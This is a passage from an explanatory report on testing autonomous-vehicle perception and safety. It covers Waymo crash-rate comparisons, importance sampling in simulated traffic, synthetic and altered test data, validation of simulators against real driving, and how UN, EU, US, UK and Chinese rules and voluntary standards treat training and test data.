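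The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

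### Why the record does not transfer by itself

The two comparisons agree that Waymo's cars crash less overall, but they give very different results for individual cities.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

IIHS had a fairly small sample for Austin. The two studies also cover different periods and kinds of crash, and they use different human benchmarks. In Waymo's figures, the reduction is largest in San Francisco, partly because the human benchmark there is high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are much closer, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix.

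The percentage therefore depends on both the city's human drivers and the robotaxis. If Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers had only 1.0, the reduction would be 33%. Waymo's own rate could also change in a new city. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. To argue that its record applies to a snowy city, Waymo would need to identify what differs there and provide separate evidence for each difference, including perception tests on local recordings.

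The fleet's crash record combines many software versions, so a large total can hide the effect of a recent update. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 7 in the first 5 million miles after the update instead of the normal 3, but the cumulative rate would rise by only about 0.01 per million miles.

An operator who tracks each version separately would need about 14 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, that would take three to four weeks if every car had the update. Detecting a doubling of serious-injury crashes would take more than 800 million miles, or about four years.

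Waymo itself decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, using a separate set of tests and a safety case, and treats the crash record only as a later check. For perception, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and have people review those that only one version missed. This isolates the effect of the software far better than comparing two periods of driving, but like the open-loop tests described earlier, it can't show how other road users would have responded to different driving.

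## Testing rare events with selected, altered and synthetic data

Even a large fleet records few dangerous moments. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated 2,000 kilometres of ordinary motorway driving with two automated cars. Neither car crashed, and no other vehicle cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of them. A developer can get dangerous moments much faster by searching old recordings, staging events or simulating them. But a 1% failure rate in these tests doesn't show how often the system would fail on the road, because the developer chose how often danger occurred.

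### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can recover the natural failure rate. It works like the earlier correction for day and night driving, but the tester makes dangerous events common on purpose and then reduces their weight. Each test run gets the weight

wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of the run's events in natural driving and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. The estimated natural failure rate is

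(1/n) Σ wᵢfᵢ

where n is the number of test runs, and fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1 of 100,000 natural runs, and the tester raises this to 1 in 10. Each of these hazardous runs then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. If 5 of 1,000 test runs fail, all of them hazardous, the natural failure rate is 5 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 5 in 10 million runs. As a check, about 100 of the test runs were hazardous, so the system fails in 5% of hazardous runs, and 5% of 1 in 100,000 is also 5 in 10 million.

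Natural testing would take about 10 million runs to produce five failures. Even five failures are so few that chance alone gives a 95% range of about 1.6 to 12 failures in 10 million runs.

Any error in the assumed natural rate changes the estimated failure rate by the same factor. If pedestrians step out in 1 of 50,000 runs, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, at 10 in 10 million. Suppose the tester based her assumed rate on 4 such events in 400,000 recorded runs. The natural rate could then be anywhere from about 1 in 370,000 to 1 in 39,000, and the failure rate from 1.4 to 13 in 10 million, even if she knew the 5% exactly. More test runs can't narrow this range, so she needs more natural data.

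The estimate also covers only the hazard she chose. The other 900 runs have a weight of about 1.1 each, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate more than 2,000-fold, to about 1 in 900. With no failures in 900 ordinary runs, she can conclude only that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 300 of them. Many failures happen in ordinary driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test of selected hazards therefore can't replace the natural driving described in the previous section.

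### The Michigan experiments

Feng, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan used importance sampling to test cars in simulated traffic. They built the traffic model from data collected by cars with recording equipment in two of the university's studies. They kept only motorway driving at 72 to 144 km/h in daylight and on dry roads, which left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes.

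They sorted the data into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes between two others. For each combination of speeds and gaps, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. Every surrounding vehicle in the simulation picks a manoeuvre once per simulated second, using these frequencies. Over about 20,000 kilometres of simulation, speeds and gaps closely matched those in the recordings.

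To make this traffic more dangerous, a program multiplies the natural probability of each possible manoeuvre, P, by the estimated chance that it will lead to a crash with the tested car. The result, V, is high for manoeuvres that are both plausible and dangerous. The program then alters the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time, the one with the highest total V. This vehicle picks its next manoeuvre with probability

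q = εP + (1 − ε) V / C

where C is the sum of V over all its manoeuvres and ε is a number such as 0.5. All other vehicles keep driving naturally. The run's weight is P/q for each altered choice, multiplied together.

The tester doesn't know how the tested car will react, so they use a stand-in driving model to estimate the chance of a crash. If the stand-in is poor, the test needs more runs but still gives the right answer on average, because ε keeps every natural manoeuvre possible. The program altered only 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the tested cars.

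In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability that the chosen vehicle makes a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes, so they trained the network only on the critical ones. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

The table shows how many runs each test needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

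| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: rule-based car, motorway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| 2021: car trained by reinforcement learning, motorway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| 2023: simulated car, two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 2023: simulated car, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| 2023: real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
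| 2023: real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Both teams checked the weighting by also running the simulated cars in unaltered traffic. In the 2023 motorway test, the car crashed in about 1 of 310 altered runs but 1 of 6.3 million unaltered ones. After weighting, the two rates agreed, as did the mix of crash types and the speed differences at impact.

This is good evidence that the weighting works, but both sides of the comparison used the same traffic model. If the model makes close cut-ins half as common as they are on real motorways, both crash rates will be wrong by a similar amount. Comparing speeds and gaps is a weak check for this error because the comparison mostly reflects ordinary driving. The 2021 model also assumes that vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently and finish every lane change within a second.

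The large speed-ups on the test tracks call for further caution. A real Lincoln sedan drove on an empty track among virtual cars, and the researchers used a simpler traffic model because the full one would have required about 10,000 laps. The car received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the test bypassed its perception. The crash rate therefore measures how well the car plans and steers when it knows where everything is.

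The 2021 paper lists the lack of perception tests as a limitation. It suggests the method could cover perception if researchers could measure how difficult a scene is to perceive and find a few variables that account for most of the difficulty. For pedestrians, these might be light, rain and how much of the body is hidden. A developer would then need to know how often each combination occurs on the road. The test images would also need to be as difficult for the detector as real ones, because importance sampling only adjusts for how often each combination appears in the test and can't correct errors caused by unnatural images.

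### Sources of rare events

| Source | Natural content | Natural frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mined recordings | All of it | No, unless the developer knows how likely each scene was to be selected |
| Staged tests with dummies | Car, sensors, road and light, but not the person | No |
| Edited recordings | The background, but not the added or moved objects | No |
| Simulators | None of the images; movements can follow recordings | Only for behaviour copied from natural data |
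| Generative world models | Appearance and movement learned from real video, with possible errors | No |

**Mined recordings.** *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's dataset of long-tail situations, the many kinds that are each rare but together happen regularly. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of up to 20 seconds, with video from eight cameras. Waymo searched its driving logs with fixed rules and a model that handles images and text, using categories such as construction zones, cut-ins, special vehicles and debris on the road. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then kept about 30% of this, leaving 0.03% of the original miles.

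The 0.03% is the combined share of everything that passed the filter, so it doesn't show how often a particular event happens, such as an animal running onto the road. To weight the results, a developer would need the share for each category. Xu and colleagues also used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to score scenes for rarity, and their dataset scored well above other driving datasets. These scores are the model's ratings of how unusual a scene is, so they can't replace a count.

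Like the in-car selection software described earlier, the search relies on automatic labels, so it can miss pedestrians that the labelling program did not label. The dataset also includes some scenes that people picked by hand, which may fill part of this gap.

The benchmark also scores driving rather than detection. Experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and a planner scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. This makes sense for hazards like a flock of birds, which is hard to label with boxes. But a planner could score well by slowing down for the wrong reason, so a good score is only indirect evidence that its perception works.

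**Staged tests.** On a test track, the car's sensors record physical objects in real light. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on approving fully automated vehicles, lists tests with pedestrian and cyclist dummies crossing at 5 km/h and 15 km/h respectively, where relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. Such tests are safe and repeatable, but a dummy may differ from a person in movement, clothing and radar reflection. A few dozen runs are also too few to show that the system rarely misses a pedestrian or cyclist.

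The choice of dummy can make a test too easy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated parking, calls for tests with the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. It defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and lets the manufacturer specify it. Unless the approval authority asks for additional tests, the testing therefore can't reveal that the system misses children smaller than the dummy.

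*NeuroNCAP* (2024) turns nuScenes recordings into three-dimensional scenes in which a tester can put another road user in the car's path. As the driving system being tested moves the car through the scene, the program generates new camera images to match. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) inserts virtual obstacles into the camera images of a real car while it is driving. Both methods keep the clutter of a real street, which is hard to model by hand. But the tester decides where and when the dangerous event happens, so its frequency is artificial even if the original recording came from a random sample of driving.

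In a simulator such as CARLA, the tester can repeat a scene exactly, change only the rain and get perfect labels. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a dataset made with CARLA that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds strong glare and heavy fog. Its images are still synthetic. Accident reports also cover only crashes that someone recorded, so they are a poor guide to how often a layout causes trouble.

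A **world model** is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, and some generative versions can output the prediction as video. Abbaspour and colleagues name Sora 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos as important examples by 2026, and describe such models as learned simulators in which a vehicle can run through possible futures. A developer can request a rare event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, without modelling the objects involved.

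World models learn from real video, which helps their output look realistic, but a generated cyclist may still change size or pass through a parked car. Rare events are probably rare in the training videos too, so the model has few examples of the events developers most need it to generate. The number of crashes it generates depends on its training data and the developer's requests, so it can't be used to estimate a crash rate. Generated video also lacks the exact labels that a conventional simulator supplies. If a detector labels the video, it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested, and the test would miss them. The same problem can occur with real video labelled by a model similar to the one being tested.

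### What synthetic training data can do

Simulated data alone can be a poor substitute for real data. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. Detectors trained only on data from the CARLA simulator did poorly on real recordings. Average precision rose almost linearly with the share of real training data, by about 1.15 percentage points for every additional 10%. The result may not carry over to ordinary cameras, where far more work has gone into realistic simulation.

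Artificial data can still help when real data are missing. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues described earlier, pretraining on artificial Boston-style images gave a little under half the gain that came from adding real Boston scenes.

Neither experiment isolates rare events. A developer who has 50 real images of wheelchair users at night may want to know whether adding 5,000 artificial ones will help. She can find out by training one detector on all her real data and another on that data plus the artificial images, then testing both on real images of wheelchair users who appear in neither training set. She should also check the common classes, since a detector can get better at detecting artificial wheelchairs and worse at everything else.

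### Whether a detector fails on the same cases

Synthetic test data need to meet a stricter standard than synthetic training data, because a network may still learn something useful from an unrealistic training image, while an unrealistic test image can produce a wrong result. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false confidence, which arises when a simulation is too easy and hides real failures, from false alarms, which arise when a simulation has unrealistic difficulties and engineers waste time on faults that don't occur on the road.

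The two errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose a tester rebuilds 1,000 real encounters in a simulator and runs the same detector on both versions.

| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the road | 920 | 30 |
| Missed on the road | 30 | 20 |

The miss rate is 5% in both the real and simulated tests, but the simulator reproduced only 20 of the 50 real misses, and 30 of its own 50 misses did not occur in the real tests. The two rates may also differ if the tester changes the mix of conditions. If the real misses were mostly in rain and the simulated ones mostly in fog, giving more weight to rain would make the simulator underestimate the real miss rate.

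Published comparisons rarely go this far. *NeuroNCAP* compared two planners' detection scores on real images from 14 nuScenes sequences and on redrawn versions that replayed the original drives, without the added collisions. UniAD's scores were practically the same on both, while VAD's differed by about 3 points. The program sometimes drew very close objects with visible errors, and a collision test has to show such objects.

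*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) measured how a network's performance changed as one car increasingly hid another. The trends in synthetic and real images had an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means exactly the same order. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know which conditions are hardest, but a rank correlation ignores the size of the errors. It could be perfect even if the network failed ten times as often on real images. The real images were also partly artificial, since the researchers had cut cars out of photographs and pasted them over others. According to the paper, no existing dataset has real scenes that precisely match the synthetic ones.

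*Sim-on-Wheels* comes closest to a matched driving test. It ran the same test with a real obstacle and with its digital copy, keeping the starting position, planned path and obstacle position identical. The car stopped without a collision in both cases, though its path differed slightly. This shows that the two versions can give the same result when the system succeeds. To find out whether their results also match when it fails, researchers would need to repeat the comparison in conditions difficult enough to cause failures.

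Most research on the gap between simulation and reality aims to reduce it, including 76% of the 235 studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues. Only 61 of the studies, about a quarter, reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor realism together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Reporting several kinds still doesn't establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's result. The wrong paint on a simulated car may not affect the detector, while a small error in headlight glare could make it miss a pedestrian. The review also cites evidence that results for the same driver-assistance system can differ between simulators, and between repeated runs in one simulator.

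### The EU test for a simulation

The EU regulation of 2022 sets out how a manufacturer must show that its simulation is credible enough to use as evidence, and names five properties. The examples in the last column apply them to pedestrian detection.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are its risks? | Can it show glare on a wet road? |
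| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce the target data? | Does the detector find as many pedestrians as on a test track? |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Do rounding errors make a pedestrian jump between frames? |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | Do the testers know that nobody has validated it for snow? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit the ODD and the assessment? | Does it include the unlit crossings in the planned area? |

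The manufacturer first chooses what to compare with the real world. The regulation suggests measures such as detection rate, vehicle positions and the moment braking starts. The manufacturer also sets the required level of agreement and must justify it for the purpose of the test. It can validate the sensor model separately or together with the simulated surroundings and vehicle. It must also identify the settings that most affect the results and make random simulations exactly repeatable.

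All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", along with the data's origin and the software version. The approval authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests. It can't approve a vehicle on simulation alone, and must conduct or witness a minimum set of real tests. The 2026 amendment left the credibility rules unchanged.

These requirements are sensible, and documenting a simulation's limits is especially useful. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement and doesn't require a comparison of individual failures. If a manufacturer chose detection rate as its measure, the simulator in the example above would match the road results perfectly even though it missed most of the real failures. An authority could close this gap by asking for a table of matched encounters.

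A simulation is harder to validate for events that almost nobody has recorded. The regulation requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulation to perform the same way in other scenarios. A manufacturer can compare simulated and real pedestrians in light rain, but the simulation is most valuable for cases such as a child running out in heavy rain at night, for which there may be no real recordings. Tests with dummies can provide some recordings, but a dummy may not closely resemble a child.

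The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to estimate how uncertainty in the data, settings and model affects the result, and to add safety margins where necessary. In the importance-sampling example, suppose the failure rate in hazardous runs is 5% in simulation but could be anywhere from 2% to 10% on the road, and the hazard could be anywhere from half to twice as common as assumed. The natural failure rate could then be anywhere from 1 to 20 in 10 million runs. A cautious manufacturer would have to base its safety case on the highest rate, or collect more real data to narrow the range.

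## What standards and approval rules ask of the data

The EU's rules for simulation are part of a larger body of standards and laws on automated vehicles, which differ in who checks a developer's evidence and when.

A standard such as ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, although a manufacturer that ignored a well-known standard might find this hard to defend in court after a crash. The EU, the UK and Japan use type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The US and Canada use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the safety standards. The regulator checks afterwards by testing vehicles on sale, investigating crashes and, if necessary, ordering recalls.

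Recent rules for automated vehicles rely heavily on the safety case, in which a developer makes a claim about safety, offers evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. For example, she might claim that her system misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians on unlit roads, and offer as evidence a test of 300 encounters without a miss. A reviewer can confirm the test result in minutes, but it takes much longer to find out whether the labels omitted any pedestrians, whether the system was trained on data from the same streets, and whether the 300 encounters resemble those the vehicle will have.

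### The UN rules of 2026

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) runs a forum in which countries from several continents agree on vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, the forum approved two texts that set the same technical requirements for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries outside the 1958 treaty, such as the US, Canada and China.

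Neither text binds manufacturers yet. The official notice for Regulation No. 185 is dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will be adopted and take effect six months later, probably on 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected wait of roughly one month.

The EU and 11 countries, including the US and China, voted for the GTR, and three countries abstained, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). It has no legal force until a country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members may adopt all or part of a GTR, and a member that can't adopt it must explain why in writing.

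The two texts have four main requirements:

- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning documented processes for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. Auditors check it.
- It must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the test methods are credible.
- It must present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
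- After approval, it must monitor the vehicles in use and report on their safety. Each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data.

UNECE's published summaries of the two texts mention no minimum number of recordings, maximum rate of label errors or required level of coverage. This fits the drafts' general approach. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained when presenting them in March 2026 that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft GTR had no single performance measure that every vehicle must meet. The draft did include a statement on artificial intelligence, which the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed to clarify in *ADS* (2025).

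A manufacturer's data therefore matter mainly as part of its safety case. A manufacturer that claims its robotaxi can drive at night in the rain needs evidence from rainy nights. The manufacturer proposes how much evidence is enough, and the authority decides whether to accept that proposal.

The texts give some guidance on what data should cover. An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. Such a change might require developers to label and count animals they now put under "other".

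The rules for checking compliance are also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes documents on vehicle rules, a British paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack instructions for assessors, and that some of the instructions don't correspond to any requirement. Two authorities could therefore examine the same safety case differently.

An approval granted in one country can be recognised in others. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approval from elsewhere. The UK replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to UNECE. A country that recognises an approval may therefore depend on another country's judgement of the data.

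The data may also pass through several companies. The British government and its vehicle certification agency have considered letting suppliers obtain approval for a driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model that uses the system. But they warn in their paper that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that buys such a system and moves its cameras would need to know which camera positions the training data included, since detectors can lose much of their accuracy when cameras are moved.

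### What reporting can and can't find

In-service reports could reveal faults in the data that the authority missed, depending on what the manufacturer measures. Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has studied warning signs that appear before them. Its researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP 2, the large American study of private drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that a randomly chosen crash would score as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832.

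Such measures are promising for planning errors, but if they rely on the car's own detections, they will not include pedestrians the car missed, which is also a weakness of Waymo's critic. The manufacturer would still need people to review a random sample of recordings.

### Guidance that is still being written

A separate document, UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), is intended to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements of the two UN texts and choose suitable evidence. The latest draft dates from 13 November 2026, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027. It gives examples and explanations but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, creates no new obligations.

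UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a July 2026 proposal, is particularly relevant to the data on human drivers with which manufacturers compare their systems. It would have manufacturers explain how they define a competent and careful driver and allow for national differences. They could compare the system with a model of a human driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both. If they use data on a population of drivers, they would have to select, process and interpret those data appropriately.

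An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping bases a test on such data. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking. The system has to avoid the collisions that this driver would avoid. A slower model driver would make the test easier, so the choice of drivers in the underlying data affects which vehicles pass.

Crash statistics raise the same problem. Suppose that human drivers overall have 4 crashes per million miles, sober and attentive drivers have 2.5, and an automated vehicle has 3. The vehicle is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. "Appropriate" data selection should rule out using the comparison with average drivers to prove a claim about careful drivers, but the proposed wording specifies no dataset or preferred method, so authorities will have to notice the difference themselves.

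None of this covers the recordings that perception systems learn from. In 2023 the UN working party on automated vehicles saw a possible need for guidance on data management, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a special group on AI. In a paper summarised in UNECE's *AI* (2025), they warned that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. They also argued that general AI laws might not suit the car industry.

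The group's April 2026 draft sorts the risks of AI into five stages, one of which is data management. Later drafts add tables of possible safety practices from ISO/PAS 8800 and other standards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting plan for one chapter lists "data as a safety-relevant engineering artefact". In practice, this means giving a dataset a specification, a version number and a record of changes, as one would for a brake part. UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing rules may need evaluation because they might not deal adequately with testing and updating AI.

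The group is due to submit its formal document in June 2027, at least three and a half years after the working party raised the question. The document will be non-binding guidance. Sweden has pointed out that authorities will eventually need to know how to assess AI, and the EU has insisted that countries should remain free to propose binding rules.

Two other proposals would go further. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested an "AI management system", which manufacturers would run alongside their safety and cybersecurity systems. It would cover the whole life of the data and the testing of models, and is meant to avoid special tests for each product and a new approval for each model update. Japan suggested examining whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. A group mandated to amend both UN texts first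 meets from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### The European Union

European Commission Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding EU rules for some fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 removed the limit on how many valet-parking vehicles a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The draft amendment's recitals, which Europalov reproduces, state that new safety tests had to come first and that some definitions needed to match the UN rules.

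The regulation is built around scenarios, and its definitions cover perception. "Critical scenarios" can involve heavy rain or a low sun that dazzles the cameras. "Operational safety" includes the absence of unreasonable risk from missed and false detections, even when no component has broken.

Manufacturers can find scenarios in two ways. In a data-based approach, they search recordings and sort the results into types, such as a car cutting in or a cyclist turning left. In a knowledge-based approach, experts work out what could go wrong from road layouts, traffic rules and past accidents. The approaches complement each other because recordings show ordinary behaviour that experts might not think of, and experts can add scenarios missing from the recordings, such as meeting a tram in a city where the test fleet has never encountered one.

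The manufacturer then has to choose values for each scenario, such as speeds and distances, and shouldn't limit them to values already observed. If the smallest gap in its recorded cut-ins was 8 metres, it should also test smaller gaps. The rule is sensible because a fleet that drives for a year will probably encounter something more extreme than a three-month recording campaign did. The manufacturer still has to decide how far beyond the recordings to go.

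Authorities may examine how the manufacturer measured coverage and what threshold it set, but the regulation doesn't fix the threshold. A manufacturer could therefore count a scenario as covered after a single successful run. Detecting one pedestrian in heavy rain gives almost no information about the miss rate, and a reviewer who only checks that every listed scenario has a result won't notice.

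A footnote in the regulation does suggest a possible acceptance criterion for overall risk, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another if they can justify it. By the formula from the section on naturalistic data, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours. The manufacturer therefore has to combine scenario tests with estimates of how often each scenario occurs, and these estimates can be wrong in all the ways described earlier.

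Training data receive much less attention. The 2022 application form has entries for the ODD, sensors, maps, acceptance criteria and the selection of scenarios, but no separate entry for the recordings from which the system learned. The authority can ask about these recordings when reviewing the safety concept, and manufacturers may keep confidential material on their own premises if they allow inspection. Whether anyone looks at the labels therefore depends on the assessor's expertise and curiosity.

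### The AI Act's data rule

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a legal definition of a good dataset. It applies to the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" AI systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for gaps and biases, and take account of where people will use the system. If a vehicle were sold in Finland, a pedestrian dataset recorded entirely in California would be hard to defend under this article.

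However, Article 10 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its requirements. The Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Manufacturers will have to meet something like Article 10 only if the Commission includes it in those rules.

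Even then, the rule would leave most of the hard decisions open. The test set in the earlier example had the right shares of night and rain but only a tenth of the rainy nights it needed. A manufacturer might call that data "sufficiently representative" and an authority might disagree, and the article contains no number that would settle the matter. But the rule would at least oblige the manufacturer to look for the gap, which none of the EU's present vehicle rules clearly requires for training data.

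### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The US has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving, and the federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. A company whose vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards can put them on the road without showing NHTSA any driving data. The company must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can demand documents when it investigates, as it did with Tesla's internal document about radar. NHTSA is therefore most likely to examine a company's data after something has gone wrong.

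When NHTSA invited comments on the draft GTR in January 2026, it asked about technical merit, supporting research, conflicts with American standards and effects on innovation. It asked no specific question about the data companies use to train or test their systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July 2026 the agency began work on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, advanced testing and data governance. The agency plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and accept comments until at least July 2027.

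States decide who may operate on their roads, and California has the best-known system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Applicants have to state their ODD and describe their testing. Revised rules that the DMV proposed in April 2025 would also require a safety case. The DMV publishes crash reports that are valuable to researchers, but companies don't have to publish the composition of their training or test sets.

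In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't define a suitable dataset. Its most useful provision for data may be the one that can make it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold relevant information. That could matter for a manufacturer that knows its test data overlap with its training data.

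China voted for the GTR and is preparing its own mandatory rules. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that these rules build on the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported in May that China planned a public consultation. For now, China approves vehicles through a pilot programme. In December 2025 the industry ministry allowed the first two car models that can drive themselves in limited conditions, with a driver ready to take over, on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

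### What the voluntary standards add

Voluntary standards cover data in more detail than most laws, and some of that detail reaches approval authorities through safety cases and the UN's draft guidance.

**ISO 21448** (2022) deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It aims to make the known hazardous ones safe and to find as many unknown ones as possible. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as a framework for defining and measuring coverage. The standard discusses machine learning, including training data, in an annex that offers only guidance.

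**UL 4600**, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. Much of it consists of prompts, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. Several concern machine learning, such as whether the training data cover the operational design domain and whether the test data are independent. The prompts make it harder to forget a topic, but the developer still chooses the pass criteria. The standard also calls for an independent assessor.

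**ISO/TS 5083** (2025) covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system. It helps connect perception tests to the safety of the whole vehicle, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers datasets in more detail.

**ISO/IEC 5259** is a series of standards on data quality for machine learning in any industry. It defines measures for properties such as completeness and representativeness, and describes how an organisation can manage them. A car developer can use these measures to report label errors consistently, but not to determine how many cyclists a test set needs.

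The table compares the main instruments. China's national rules are still in preparation, so it leaves them out.

| Instrument | Binding? | Asks for evidence of coverage? | Addresses training data? | Who sees the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Probably from 30 January 2027, in countries that apply it | Yes, through the safety case | No dataset threshold in UNECE's summaries | The authority granting approval |
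| GTR No. 26 | Only after a country adopts it | Yes, through the safety case | No dataset threshold in UNECE's summaries | Depends on national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Yes, with no fixed threshold | No separate entry in the 2022 application form | The approval authority and its technical experts |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Not directly for vehicles | Yes, as representative data | Yes | Depends on future vehicle rules |
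| US federal rules | Yes, but none specific to automated driving | No | No | NHTSA, mostly in investigations |
| California permits | Yes | A description of testing | No specific dataset rule | The DMV, which publishes some reports |
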